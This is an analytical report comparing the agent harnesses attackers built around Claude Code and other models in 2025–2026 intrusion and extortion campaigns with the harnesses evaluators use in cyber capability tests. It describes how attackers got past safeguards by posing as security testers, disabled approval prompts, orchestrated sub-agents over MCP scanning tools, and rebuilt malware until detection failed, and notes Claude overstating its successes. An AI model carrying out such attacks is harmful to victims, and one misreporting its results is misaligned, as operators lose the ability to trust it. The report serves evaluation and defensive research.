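# Attackers' AI agent frameworks and evaluators' cyber test harnesses compared

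## What a harness is and how it changes what a model can do

A language model takes in and produces text. On its own, it cannot open a file, scan a network or keep notes from one day to the next. A harness is the software around the model that gives it tools and memory to do these things, along with instructions and limits. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code are sold as a harness and model together, and the model runs commands and edits files to carry out a user's request. In two 2025 campaigns, attackers connected a commercial coding agent to ordinary security tools and used it in real intrusions. Companies and government institutes use their own harnesses to test the same kind of models for dangerous cyber abilities.

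The terms "harness" and "scaffold" don't have settled meanings. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "agent harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms, and reserves "evaluation harness" for the infrastructure that hands out tasks, records the steps and grades the results. A cyber test has both kinds of harness, with the agent harness running inside the evaluation harness. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* distinguishes the harness, which runs the loop, from the scaffolding, which is the instructions, tools and format that the model works from. Evaluators mostly ignore this distinction and tend to use "scaffold" for both.

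There is more agreement on what an agent is. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines it as a model paired with a harness, and any score applies to the pair.

### One turn of the agent loop

Most agents work in a loop in which the model reasons about the task, calls a tool, and gets the tool's output before reasoning again. For example, the task might be a small puzzle where the model has to find a string hidden in a scrambled file in a folder. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines the harness as everything around this loop.

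The harness first assembles the context, which is all the text the model will see on this turn: standing instructions, a description of each tool, the task, and a record of what has happened so far. The model generates some reasoning and then a request in a fixed format, for instance to list the folder's contents. The request is only text, so the harness must parse it, check it against any permissions that apply, run the command (in a test, usually on an isolated machine) and collect the output or error message. It adds the result to the record, so the next turn starts with a slightly longer context. The model has no memory of earlier turns beyond what the harness includes in that context.

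The loop ends when something confirms success or the agent reaches a limit. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes it as two nested loops. In the inner loop, the agent acts and observes for at most N rounds, 20 by default in the paper's experiments. The outer loop wipes the agent's memory and starts again, for at most k attempts. The outer loop only makes sense where the attacker can reset the target. An attacker can reset a copy of a program on their own machine, but not a live login page that locks the account after a few failures, so k is 1 for the login page.

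Small choices inside this loop can decide whether a run succeeds. Li and colleagues paired four configurable harnesses with five models on command-line and office tasks. One harness, PI, sets no default time limit on commands, and 34 of its runs hung on a final command that never returned. Another, OpenHands, stops a run after repeated identical failing actions. This rule ended 55 runs, only one of which scored above zero. In 48 of the 55, the model was Kimi K3, which kept sending an edit request without the required content. On one of these tasks, Kimi had completed its design but written no code when OpenHands stopped it, and the same design passed under two other harnesses. The models could mostly repair their mistakes. In a sample of 192 failure signals, 180 of the responses came from the model without prompting by the harness. The outcome usually depended on whether the failure came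 back as text the model could use.

### What can differ between two harnesses

Two harnesses can differ in at least six places.

- The central agent program runs the loop, holds the standing instructions and enforces permissions, including which commands wait for a person's approval. It may be a ready-made coding agent or a short loop that someone wrote for one purpose.
- Tools are whatever the model can call. A plain set-up offers little more than a command line and a Python interpreter. A richer one wraps individual programs, each with its own description. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for this wrapping, and an MCP server is a program that offers a tool to a model through it. Because the standard is common, a user can attach the same server to any harness that supports it, and the tool behind it can be a commodity one, such as a widely available scanner.
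- Memory covers what stays in the context as the record outgrows it, and what the harness stores outside the model and reads back later (persistent context). The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) keeps the model's plan apart from the conversation and appends the current version to every turn.
- Division of labour: one model instance can do everything, or it can hand parts of the task to sub-agents, which are further instances with a context of their own. Some developers use "orchestrator" for the program that coordinates them.
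- Budget and retries set how many rounds, how much text and how much time an attempt gets, and how many attempts there are. More attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds, which evaluators report as pass@k.
- Checking is the job of the verifier, whatever tells the agent or its operator that a step has really worked. It can be an exact test, a person, or the model's own opinion of its work. The last is weak: Li and colleagues found that many of the remaining failures came at the very end of a run, when the agent took its own check as proof that the task was done.

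These parts act at different times and may improve different things. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) points out that planning may help an agent finish a task, while a final check may only reduce how often someone accepts a wrong result as finished. The effects also overlap, since a good plan prevents some of the errors that a check would have caught. The gains from separate parts therefore do not simply add up, and the clearest way to measure what one part contributes is to remove it and keep the rest the same.

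### How far the harness moves a score

In several recent comparisons, changing the harness changed a model's score considerably. On 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 solved 57% under OpenHands and 30% under PI, while GPT-6 Astra solved 49% under OpenHands and 60% under PI. The ranking of the two models therefore depends on the harness. Claude's lead under OpenHands is five tasks, with one scored run per task, and could be noise, but its 19-task deficit under PI is hard to attribute to chance.

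Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered his predictions in advance and ran five models through three harnesses on GAIA, a set of general-assistant questions that require web browsing and file reading. On the harder questions, the choice of harness changed the score of one model, Claude Opus 4.7, by as much as 28 points. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software defect; counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. His baseline harness also had somewhat different tools from the other two, so part of the gap may come from the tools rather than the structure of the loop. *How good is your harness?* statistically separates the effects of harness and model on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, and reports that picking the best harness gains about as much as picking the best model. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), the share of general tasks that one model fully completed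 varied by 13.5 points across harnesses, and no harness was best for all ten models.

Some studies found that changing the harness had a smaller effect. Li and colleagues cite one in which pass rates barely changed, although the amount of text processed per solved task differed up to 40-fold, and another in which scores varied more between models than between harnesses. Starace cites a comparison of 33 scaffolds in which absolute scores shifted but the rank order of agents remained stable.

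It is also unclear whether the effect fades as models improve. Li and colleagues cite a finding that weaker models are more sensitive to the harness. Starace predicted the same, but at the harder level in his data, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from a structured harness. I would not read much into either result alone (three harnesses are few), but together they mean we can't assume the effect will fade.

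These measurements all used terminal, office or assistant tasks. In security, Wei and colleagues showed that an adversary with no outside help and a very small amount of computing could improve an agent's results on a set of beginners' hacking puzzles by more than 40% over its baseline.

### Elicitation, and what a test has to match

Elicitation means getting the best performance a model can give on a task, through prompts, tools, budget or further training. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists typical techniques: prompting the model to break a task down, giving it access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and keeping the best, and having several instances criticise one another. It cites research that estimates the gains are comparable to training the model with five to twenty times as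 much computing power.

The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a model got in a test and the score it could have got with a better set-up. If S(m, e) is the score of model m under set-up e, which includes the harness and everything else the tester chose, then the gap between the test's set-up t and a better set-up b is S(m, b) − S(m, t). Nobody can observe the largest possible gap, because nobody can try every set-up. A score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, treats its own published figures this way. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim made without describing the elicitation behind it is only a claim about a testing configuration.

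A lower bound on a model's ability is enough for ordinary product comparisons, but not for safety tests, where a developer wants to conclude from a poor score that an adversary could not do the dangerous thing either. Success under a weak set-up is informative, since a better-equipped adversary can presumably do at least as much, but failure under one is almost no evidence that the adversary would fail too. If t is the test set-up and a is the adversary's, the developer's conclusion holds only when S(m, t) is at least as high as S(m, a), which does not require t to be the best possible set-up.

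Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls this human-bounding elicitation. A red team, a group of people who play the attacker, stands in for the real adversary, and the bound holds if the team is more capable than that adversary. Judging this means comparing their labour and skill. A hundred full-time contractors probably outmatch the lone attackers they stand for, but no team outmatches the whole open-source community over time. As that community publishes better harnesses, an old test result no longer gives a valid bound, so Redwood Research suggests rerunning the tests periodically.

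The principle appears in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter commits signatories to "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to the risk in question. Developers' own policies contain similar language but could be more detailed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's rule that elicitation resources should be extrapolated to those of the actors in its threat model, and notes that the developer could say more about what those resources are.

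That omission matters because adversaries differ so much. UK AISI separates their technical ability to apply elicitation techniques, their expertise in the field and their access to computing power, and an attacker may have much of one and little of another. Evaluators have an advantage too, because the European code gives them access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, whereas attackers who use a commercial product have to get around its safeguards first. But when the AI system fails at something a human could easily handle, an attacker can fix the problem and carry on, while an automated test scores the run as a failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists such failures among the ways a test can understate risk.

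### Three meanings of "more"

Evaluators mostly measure cyber ability with two kinds of exercise. A capture-the-flag task (CTF) is a security puzzle that the agent solves by finding a hidden string, the flag. Cybench, a common CTF benchmark, takes its puzzles from four competitions and covers subjects such as cryptography and web applications. In the version that *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) ran, the grader looks for the right string in the agent's answer. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines where an agent can practise a whole attack and evaluators can score it. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) makes the usual argument for ranges, that CTFs are easy to grade but miss much of what realistic penetration testing involves. It adds that existing range tasks often have small networks and fixed attack paths.

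There is some reason to suspect that attackers in 2025 got more out of the models than evaluators had. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, third parties have reportedly used scaffolding to reveal greater cyber capabilities in some models than pre-release testing had measured. Those third parties were not necessarily attackers, though, and the report warns that evidence about attackers comes mainly from incident reports and threat intelligence, which rarely allow confident attribution. The comparison is also ambiguous, because "more" can mean at least three things.

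With a different harness, an agent can complete harder single tasks, such as finding a flaw or writing an exploit, that it failed to do in the test. CTF scores measure this ability most directly.

A harness can greatly increase a model's ability to complete long chains of steps, even if the model gets no better at any one step. If an agent completes each step of a 20-step operation with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it finishes the whole operation about 12% of the time. If a verifier catches each failure and allows one retry, each step succeeds with probability 0.99, and the agent finishes about 82% of the time. These numbers are only an illustration, because real steps are not independent and a live target does not always permit a second try. Cyber ranges are the natural place to measure this effect.

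The third meaning is that one person can attack more targets. If a harness cuts the operator's work on each victim from forty hours to four, one person can handle ten times as many victims, even if the agent cannot solve any new puzzles or complete longer attack chains. The European code names "attack scaling" as a source of cyber risk alongside automated vulnerability discovery and exploit generation. Success rates on CTFs and ranges do not measure this scaling, because neither exercise is designed to count the hours an operator spends on each target.

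## What the attackers of 2025 built

Anthropic has published architectures for two campaigns, GTG-2002 and GTG-1002, that ran on its coding agent in 2025. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", the company's label for people or groups that abuse AI. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes GTG-2002, and its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes GTG-1002. In both campaigns, the attackers got past Claude's safeguards for a time by presenting their intrusions as legitimate security testing.

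GTG-2002, a single person, added a file of standing instructions to Claude Code. GTG-1002, a well-resourced group, built its own software around Claude Code to run several instances of Claude against many targets at once.

### GTG-2002: one operator and an instruction file

GTG-2002 stole data and threatened to publish it unless the victims paid. Anthropic says the operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The ransom notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, although the summary of its report puts some demands above $500,000.

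The actor ran Claude Code on an operating system that comes with standard penetration-testing programs installed. Claude Code can already use the command line, so the actor presumably didn't need to wrap each program separately. Anthropic describes no MCP servers, sub-agents or coordinating program in this campaign.

The only custom part of the harness was the instruction file, which gave Claude Code the same context in every interaction. It contained attack methods, rules for prioritising targets, a checklist for each new network and an instruction to keep logs. Anthropic calls the file a guide to the actor's preferences and says Claude Code still made tactical and strategic decisions, such as how to get into a network and which data to take. The file made the attacks similar across victims, and Claude Code adapted them to each organisation.

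With this set-up, Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collected credentials during live intrusions, and wrote disguised versions of an existing tool. When the first disguises failed, it made new ones. It also sorted the stolen files, used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes.

It is hard to tell how much of this the agent did unattended. Anthropic describes Claude as both a consultant and an active operator, and says in its November report that humans were still very much in the loop in this earlier operation. In a sample session summary in the August report, the actor had turned off the agent's requests for approval, but Anthropic labels these samples as simulated, so they illustrate the activity rather than record it.

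Anthropic concludes that one operator with AI can have the impact of a whole criminal team. The number of victims makes this plausible, but Anthropic does not estimate how many hours the operator worked or how many victims a similar criminal would have reached without Claude.

An attacker can also use a model throughout an operation without building any harness. The August report describes a Chinese actor who used Claude as an adviser, programmer and analyst for nine months against Vietnamese infrastructure. The actor used it for 12 of the 14 categories of attacker behaviour in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that security teams use to classify attacks, and appears to have compromised major telecommunications providers.

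### GTG-1002: an orchestration layer over commodity tools

Anthropic detected GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

People supplied the targets. An orchestration layer split each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning for vulnerabilities, testing credentials or extracting data, and gave each task to a Claude sub-agent that did not see the rest of the operation. The sub-agents used tools through MCP servers. The orchestration layer recorded what they had done and found, gathered results from separate sessions, and moved the attack from one phase to the next.

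Anthropic's account doesn't make clear whether Claude or conventional code did the planning. One passage describes Claude as the orchestration system that breaks the attack into tasks. Another describes it as an "execution engine" inside a larger automated system that contains the orchestration logic. If Claude did the planning, the framework depended on the model's ability to run a long operation, but if conventional code did it, the model only had to complete short tasks and the attackers supplied the part that is difficult for models. Both may have done some of the planning, but the published description doesn't show how much each did.

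The MCP servers covered five kinds of work:

- running commands remotely on dedicated penetration-testing machines
- controlling a web browser to examine web applications
- analysing code for security flaws
- connecting to testing frameworks that check vulnerabilities systematically
- receiving callbacks, which are signals that a target sends to a machine under the attacker's control when an exploit has worked.

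Callbacks give the attacker evidence from outside the model, which was useful because Claude sometimes claimed successes it had not had.

Almost all the tools behind these servers were off-the-shelf network scanners, database exploitation frameworks, password crackers and programs for analysing compiled software. The group's custom work went into connecting them. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later Anthropic analysis, adds that Claude Code ran on a standard penetration-testing system, as it had for GTG-2002, and carried out dozens of operations through the MCP servers without waiting for instructions.

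Throughout the campaign, Claude used structured text files as memory, listing the services it had discovered, the credentials and data it had collected, and how far each attack had progressed. These files let operators resume after an interruption or pass the work to a colleague without reconstructing it by hand. The framework also kept a separate context for each target, so findings from different victims did not get mixed up.

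### The phases of the campaign

Anthropic divides the operation into six phases. The agents did most of the work in all but the first, and people stepped in mainly before the attack became more intrusive.

| Phase | What the software did | Where people stepped in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Starting the campaign | Began reconnaissance against several targets in parallel | Chose the targets and started the agents |
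| 2. Reconnaissance | Catalogued exposed systems, examined how users log in and looked for weak points | Gave overall direction only |
| 3. Finding and testing vulnerabilities | Wrote exploits for the weaknesses, tested them and documented the results | Approved the move to active exploitation |
| 4. Collecting credentials and moving through the network | Extracted credentials, worked out which systems each one opened and mapped the internal network | Reviewed the credentials and authorised access to especially sensitive systems |
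| 5. Collecting data | Queried databases, extracted records and sorted them by intelligence value | Approved the final selection of data to take |
| 6. Documentation | Kept records of the attack from beginning to end | Used the records to plan further work |

Anthropic's example from the third phase shows how Claude and the attackers divided the work. Claude scanned a target and found a flaw that let an outsider make the server send requests on their behalf. It researched ways to use the flaw, wrote an exploit, confirmed through a callback that it worked and produced a report. The software then paused until a person had briefly reviewed and approved the exploit. Claude used it to get in and began mapping the internal systems.

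The agents therefore had a lot of freedom within a phase but much less to move to the next one. Guru and colleagues describe Claude adapting to infrastructure that nobody had anticipated and choosing what to examine next. The group still decided whether to break in, whether to use stolen credentials, and what to do with the data. Anthropic has evidence that the group then handed lasting access to other teams, which suggests that the framework was one part of a larger intelligence operation.

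Anthropic's two accounts differ slightly on who controlled the download of stolen data. In the November report's example of a database theft, Claude autonomously downloads the results "to local system", and a person then approves the final selection. Guru and colleagues write that a human directed the final download to the attacker's machine. The accounts are compatible if the first download went to an intermediate machine, but neither includes that detail.

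### The 80 to 90 percent figure

Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the campaign's tactical work independently and that human operators did the rest. It inferred this from the volume of requests, the pace of the operation and patterns of activity. At its peak the campaign sent thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several operations per second. No person could type that fast, so the software must have run unattended at least some of the time.

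The exact share is much less certain, because Anthropic does not say what it is a share of. If it is a share of requests, it will be high for almost any automated attack, since one scan can generate many requests while a human decision may take a single message. If it is a share of working time, it depends on what the operators did when they were not using Claude. They had to build the framework, maintain the machines it ran on and read its reports, and much of that work would not appear in Claude's usage data. Humans therefore probably did a larger share of the whole operation than the estimate suggests.

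Tactical work also excludes choosing the targets and setting the campaign's purpose. The figure measures how the work was divided, so it can't show whether Claude did anything harder than it had done in tests.

### What the published record leaves out

For an evaluator who wants to compare these harnesses with a test harness, the published record has three serious omissions.

Neither case study names the model version in its text. Anthropic has run Claude Code with a series of models, so without knowing which one the attackers used, nobody outside the company can run the same model in a different harness and compare the results.

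There is also no success rate per attempt. GTG-1002 compromised "a handful" of roughly 30 targets, but that doesn't show how often each exploit worked, how many times the agents retried, or whether the operators abandoned some targets early. The figure of 17 for GTG-2002 counts victims, and Anthropic does not say how many organisations the actor tried and failed to enter.

The third omission is the token count. Anthropic reports the peak request rate, but not how much text the models read and wrote over the campaign. Without that total, readers can't tell whether the attackers' harness used about as many tokens as the evaluators' or, say, a hundred times as many.

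The record also comes mainly from Anthropic, which says it can see only Claude usage. It could not directly observe code the attackers wrote elsewhere, other models they might have used, or most of what happened on the victims' networks. Other published accounts have added little. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* lists GTG-1002's techniques, and nearly every line cites Anthropic's report, so the entry is useful as an index but not as independent confirmation.

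Anthropic's description of the architecture is still credible, because Anthropic could see the requests reaching its models and any competent developer could connect the ordinary parts it describes. The claims about how well the architecture worked are weaker, because they depend on numbers that Anthropic has not published.

### Public frameworks of the same shape

Attackers in 2025 could use an existing orchestration layer instead of writing their own. HexStrike AI and Villager, two public frameworks that appeared that summer, had the same basic design as the GTG-1002 framework: a language model, a coordinating program, and MCP connections to commodity tools.

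HexStrike AI is an open-source penetration testing project. According to SC Media's *HexStrike AI pentesting framework abused to exploit Citrix vulnerabilities*, it lets models such as Claude, GPT or Copilot operate more than 150 security tools through an MCP server. A layer between the model and the tools turns a general request into an ordered series of steps. Check Point, a security company that reported on the framework in September 2025, describes "more than 150 specialized agents". But WWT's *Partner POV HexStrike AI When LLMs Meet Zero Day Exploitation*, which carries Check Point's longer account, equates those agents with the tools, so they are not 150 separate instances of a model.

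The evidence that criminals used HexStrike AI successfully is weak. SC Media, citing Check Point's findings, reported that they had exploited flaws in Citrix products with it. iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks* more cautiously describes screenshots of dark-web posts in which "alleged threat actors" discussed the framework. Check Point Research's bulletin says that threat actors "tried to repurpose it". The posts are good evidence that attackers were interested, and the results they describe may be true, but people on criminal forums have reasons to exaggerate. Check Point's claim that the framework cuts exploitation time from days to minutes is a vendor's estimate.

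Villager comes from a Chinese group called Cyberspike. *Cyberspike Villager* (Regalado and Rousseau, 2025) describes its internals in more detail than Anthropic gives for GTG-1002. An operator states an objective in plain language. A task manager breaks it into subtasks, identifies which depend on others, runs the independent ones in parallel, and has the model replan when one fails. The models come from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Villager runs standard security tools inside containers (isolated environments it creates when needed) and can also control a browser or execute code directly. It uses a database of 4,201 prompts to make decisions and forces the model's output into a fixed format that the next program can read.

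Regalado and Rousseau work for Straiker, a company that sells security for AI agents. Their analysis of the code is probably reliable, because they had the software itself. They also describe Villager as already deployed "in the wild", but their evidence is that it appeared on VirusTotal, where anyone can upload a suspicious file for scanning. An upload shows that somebody had a copy, but not that they used it in an attack. The roughly 10,000 downloads in two months don't show this either, since they include any by researchers and curious developers. Straiker names no victim, and the attack scenarios in its report illustrate what Villager could do.

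### Frameworks in the threat reports of 2026

Threat reports from 2026 describe more of these frameworks. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group that broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. The actor found management pages exposed to the internet and logged in with weak or reused passwords. AWS saw no exploitation of flaws in the firewalls. The actor left plans, source code and victims' data on a publicly accessible server, where Amazon's researchers read them.

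The actor used at least two commercial model providers. One model wrote tools, planned attacks and helped with day-to-day operations, and another supplied extra plans when the actor got stuck inside a network. The models also wrote a reconnaissance program that chained open-source scanners together and produced prioritized target lists. AWS does not describe a central framework, but Computing's *AI-powered hacker breaches 600 FortiGate firewalls, Amazon warns* reports that researchers who separately analysed the exposed server found a custom MCP server called ARXON at the centre of the operation. According to CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries*, ARXON passed reconnaissance results to Claude and DeepSeek and returned step-by-step plans during live intrusions, while an ordinary program called CHECKER2 connected to many networks in parallel.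 The campaign therefore reached so many networks largely through conventional automation, and it did not use sub-agents as GTG-1002 did.

The actor's own notes also record failures, which Anthropic's reports on 2025 mostly lack. AWS found that the actor largely failed at anything beyond the most straightforward attack paths. The plans contained technically accurate commands, but when a target was patched or differed from the plan, the actor could not debug the problem and moved on to an easier victim. This set-up let one unskilled person reach far more targets, but apparently did little to help them break into harder ones. A harness in which the model reads the error message and tries again might have done better, though AWS's account doesn't include the evidence to test that.

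Most people who misuse AI for hacking build nothing like GTG-1002. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 and that had enough detail to classify. About 80 percent had misused Claude Code, so access to a coding agent does not distinguish the dangerous actors. The most common use was developing malware and other tools, which 69 percent of the actors did. Only 54 used the model to move through a victim's network. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) similarly described productivity gains for attackers in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development. In May, the group wrote of a shift to "industrial-scale application" of the models.

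Guru and colleagues argue that the harness will increasingly distinguish the most dangerous actors from the rest. Their main evidence is GTG-1002, which received the maximum score of 100 on Anthropic's risk scale although it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors. This shows that counting techniques misses something. But a single case can't show how much the orchestration layer contributed to the intrusions, especially since Anthropic designed the scale and scores it partly by its investigators' judgement.

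Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026 and describes several frameworks that go further than those of 2025. A Russian espionage actor, GTG-20006, used Claude Code to automate most of its operation, from phishing to theft. One workflow monitored whether security products had detected the group's malware, then modified and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. The human operator mainly adjusted the reusable instructions that drove the workflows.

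GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group, ran what Anthropic calls agent swarms. A lead agent split up the work among many sub-agents running in parallel, and a campaign memory kept target lists, credentials and standing instructions between sessions. The group also ran a loop for finding new vulnerabilities in security appliances. Agents examined the software, proposed possible flaws, wrote exploits and tested them on copies in the group's own lab, where they could retry freely. One such workflow produced more than a dozen possible, previously unknown vulnerabilities in a month. Most of the attackers' harnesses described so far helped people reach more victims, but this loop was built to solve harder problems. Anthropic does not say how many of the possible vulnerabilities were real, but it says the group validated several flaws in one major security product.

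Anthropic says that two other attackers, the Russian-speaking criminal actor GTG-50020 and the French-speaking hacktivist GTG-50029, used publicly available frameworks such as PentAGI, which reproduce much of the structure that GTG-1002 had to build. GTG-50020 had one set-up in which a person directed parallel agents against a chosen target, and another in which agents attacked web applications without supervision. GTG-50029 had sub-agents for reconnaissance and code review, and used them to vet findings from different AI models. It gained internal access to at least 14 of its 42 tracked targets. This is the closest figure to a success rate in these reports, but the targets included political parties, media and think-tanks, whose defences may have been much weaker than those of the companies and agencies that GTG-1002 attacked.

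GTG-50029 also ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, which bill a model's use to a customer's account. Unlike an evaluator, who has to pay for every token, the attacker could spend other people's money until the victims noticed.

The September report names the model families involved in the cyber cases (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) and says none of the activity used Anthropic's more capable Fable or Mythos models. It still does not give token counts or the model versions used in individual campaigns. According to the report, humans generally kept control of choosing targets, reviewing results and turning them into money, even where agents worked alone for hours or days. Several of the most serious compromises came from operations where a person directed every step.

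## What evaluators run their cyber tests with

Most published cyber tests use a much simpler harness than GTG-1002's. One model instance works at a command line on one target, and a program checks its answer. Evaluators with more money give the model far longer to work and replace puzzles with simulated networks. Their public reports seldom describe the agent program, so it is harder to tell whether they also use anything like the attackers' orchestration.

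METR (2024) recommended a minimum harness for testing dangerous abilities. It should let the model reason step by step, run commands and see their output, and manage tasks too long for its context. METR supplied baseline agents of this kind and expected developers to have significantly better ones. It described its recommendations as informed guesses.

### The loop in the academic benchmarks

InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF and Cybench are collections of CTF tasks that academics assembled from human competitions. InterCode-CTF has 100 tasks from a contest for high-school students, though Wei and colleagues excluded 10 as unsolvable. NYU CTF has 200 from New York University's annual contest, and Cybench has 40. Each task comes with a description and some starter files.

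Wei and colleagues' set-up is a good example of a harness for these tasks. They ran a single model inside the agent published by the NYU CTF team, with no sub-agents and no memory carried over between attempts.

They made one change to the original agent, removing a tool that let the model give up, so that it would work on the tasks for longer. A model with that tool can stop with most of its rounds unused. Two teams using the same agent and round limit could therefore get different amounts of effort from the model if only one of them removes the tool.

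According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, developers running CTF tests usually give the agent direct access to a command line and to software for writing exploits. They may also write special prompts or fine-tune the model. The Forum says there is no standard way of doing this, which makes it difficult to compare results between developers.

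The Forum also lists ways in which CTFs differ from real attacks. The instructions tell the agent exactly what to look for, whereas a real attacker works with more ambiguity, and the model may have seen published solutions during training. Both differences make the tasks easier. They also help explain why a CTF harness can be so simple, since it doesn't have to choose between victims or keep track of previously stolen data.

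### How many attempts and how much text

Wei and colleagues compiled the limits that earlier evaluations set on attempts per task and rounds per attempt. Two of their entries come from system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with their models. For 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the limits that the institute applied to a long series of models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A dash in the table below means that Wei and colleagues list no figure, although the evaluation may still have had a limit.

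| Evaluation | Attempts per task | Limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| InterCode (2023) | – | 1 to 10 rounds |
| NYU CTF (2024) | 5 | – |
| Cybench (2024) | 3 | – |
| UK and US institutes' joint test of OpenAI's o1 (2024) | 10 | 1 to 100 rounds |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 30 | – |
| OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025) | 12 | – |
| AISI, easier CTF tasks (2026) | 10 for older models, 5 for newer ones | 2.5 million tokens |
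| AISI, harder CTF tasks (2026) | 5 | 50 million tokens |
| AISI, cyber ranges (2026) | 5 or 10, depending on the model | 100 million tokens |

Pass@k scores depend heavily on the number of attempts. If a model solves a task in one run out of 20, and the runs are independent, its pass@3 is about 14%, its pass@12 about 46% and its pass@30 about 79%. A Cybench score with three attempts and a system-card score with 30 would therefore differ widely for the same model in the same harness.

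Evaluators can also run more attempts than the k they report. OpenAI calculated its pass@12 from 16 runs of each task. Wei and colleagues give a formula for this. If a model succeeds in c of n runs, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The formula gives the chance that k runs, picked at random from the n, include at least one success. With one success in 16 runs, pass@12 is 12/16, or 0.75. The final score is the average over all tasks.

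*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes pass@k as the main statistic AISI reports in its pre-deployment tests. It also warns that pass@k shows what a model solved but not how, and that software bugs in the test can distort it.

The 2026 limits are in tokens rather than rounds. The two can't be converted, since a round might be one short command or a long program with pages of output. Under AISI's limits, ten attempts at a range (a simulated network) with 100 million tokens each can use up to a billion tokens for one model. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and the testing company Irregular concluded that evaluators need large budgets to understand recent models. AISI's *More compute, more capability* adds that raising the limits changes the measured ability.

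Nobody can say whether GTG-1002 used more or less than a billion tokens on a typical victim. The closest measure to a budget in Anthropic's November report is time. In its example of finding and exploiting a flaw, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and the human operator for 2 to 10 minutes. In its example of a database theft, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours and the operator for 5 to 20 minutes.

### Institutes, contractors and developers

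AISI runs its tests on Inspect, a framework it open-sourced in April 2024. Inspect handles prompts, tool use, long dialogues and grading, so it is mainly an evaluation harness. Later that year AISI offered a bounty for new evaluations and agent scaffolds, which suggests the institute thought outsiders might build better agents than its own.

AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on CTF tasks at four levels, from technical non-expert to expert, and on two cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The model completed the whole range in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The other range, Cooling Tower, focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment. The model did not complete it, but AISI later reported that a newer version of the model did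 so in three of ten attempts.

These targets are easier than many real ones. AISI notes that the ranges have no active defenders, often lack the defensive software of a real network, and don't penalise the model for actions that would set off alarms. Its account of the test gives the token budgets and describes the targets in some detail, but leaves out which tools the agent had, how it managed its memory and whether several instances worked together, which are the parts that made GTG-1002's framework unusual.

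AISI's US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It took part in the o1 test in the table under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute. It has continued to test models with AISI. In July 2026 the two published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. They found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber ability. The o1 limits of ten attempts and up to 100 rounds are almost two years old, so they are a poor guide to what CAISI does today.

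Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a private company that tests models for developers. For its paper *From Scripts to Strategy*, it ran Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 48 challenges in web exploitation, cryptography, attacks on compiled programs, reverse engineering and network attacks. Opus 4 solved 31 and Sonnet 4 solved 25. Anthropic published the detailed results in its model card, so a developer's card can contain results from another organization's harness.

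Models tend to run only a few commands per message, which wastes the test's limited rounds and fills the context, so Irregular told them to run several reconnaissance commands at once. Opus 4 did so, and Irregular says this made it more likely to finish a challenge. Given the same instruction, the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 usually ran only two or three simple commands. Irregular compared different models rather than the same model with and without the instruction, so its results don't isolate the instruction's effect.

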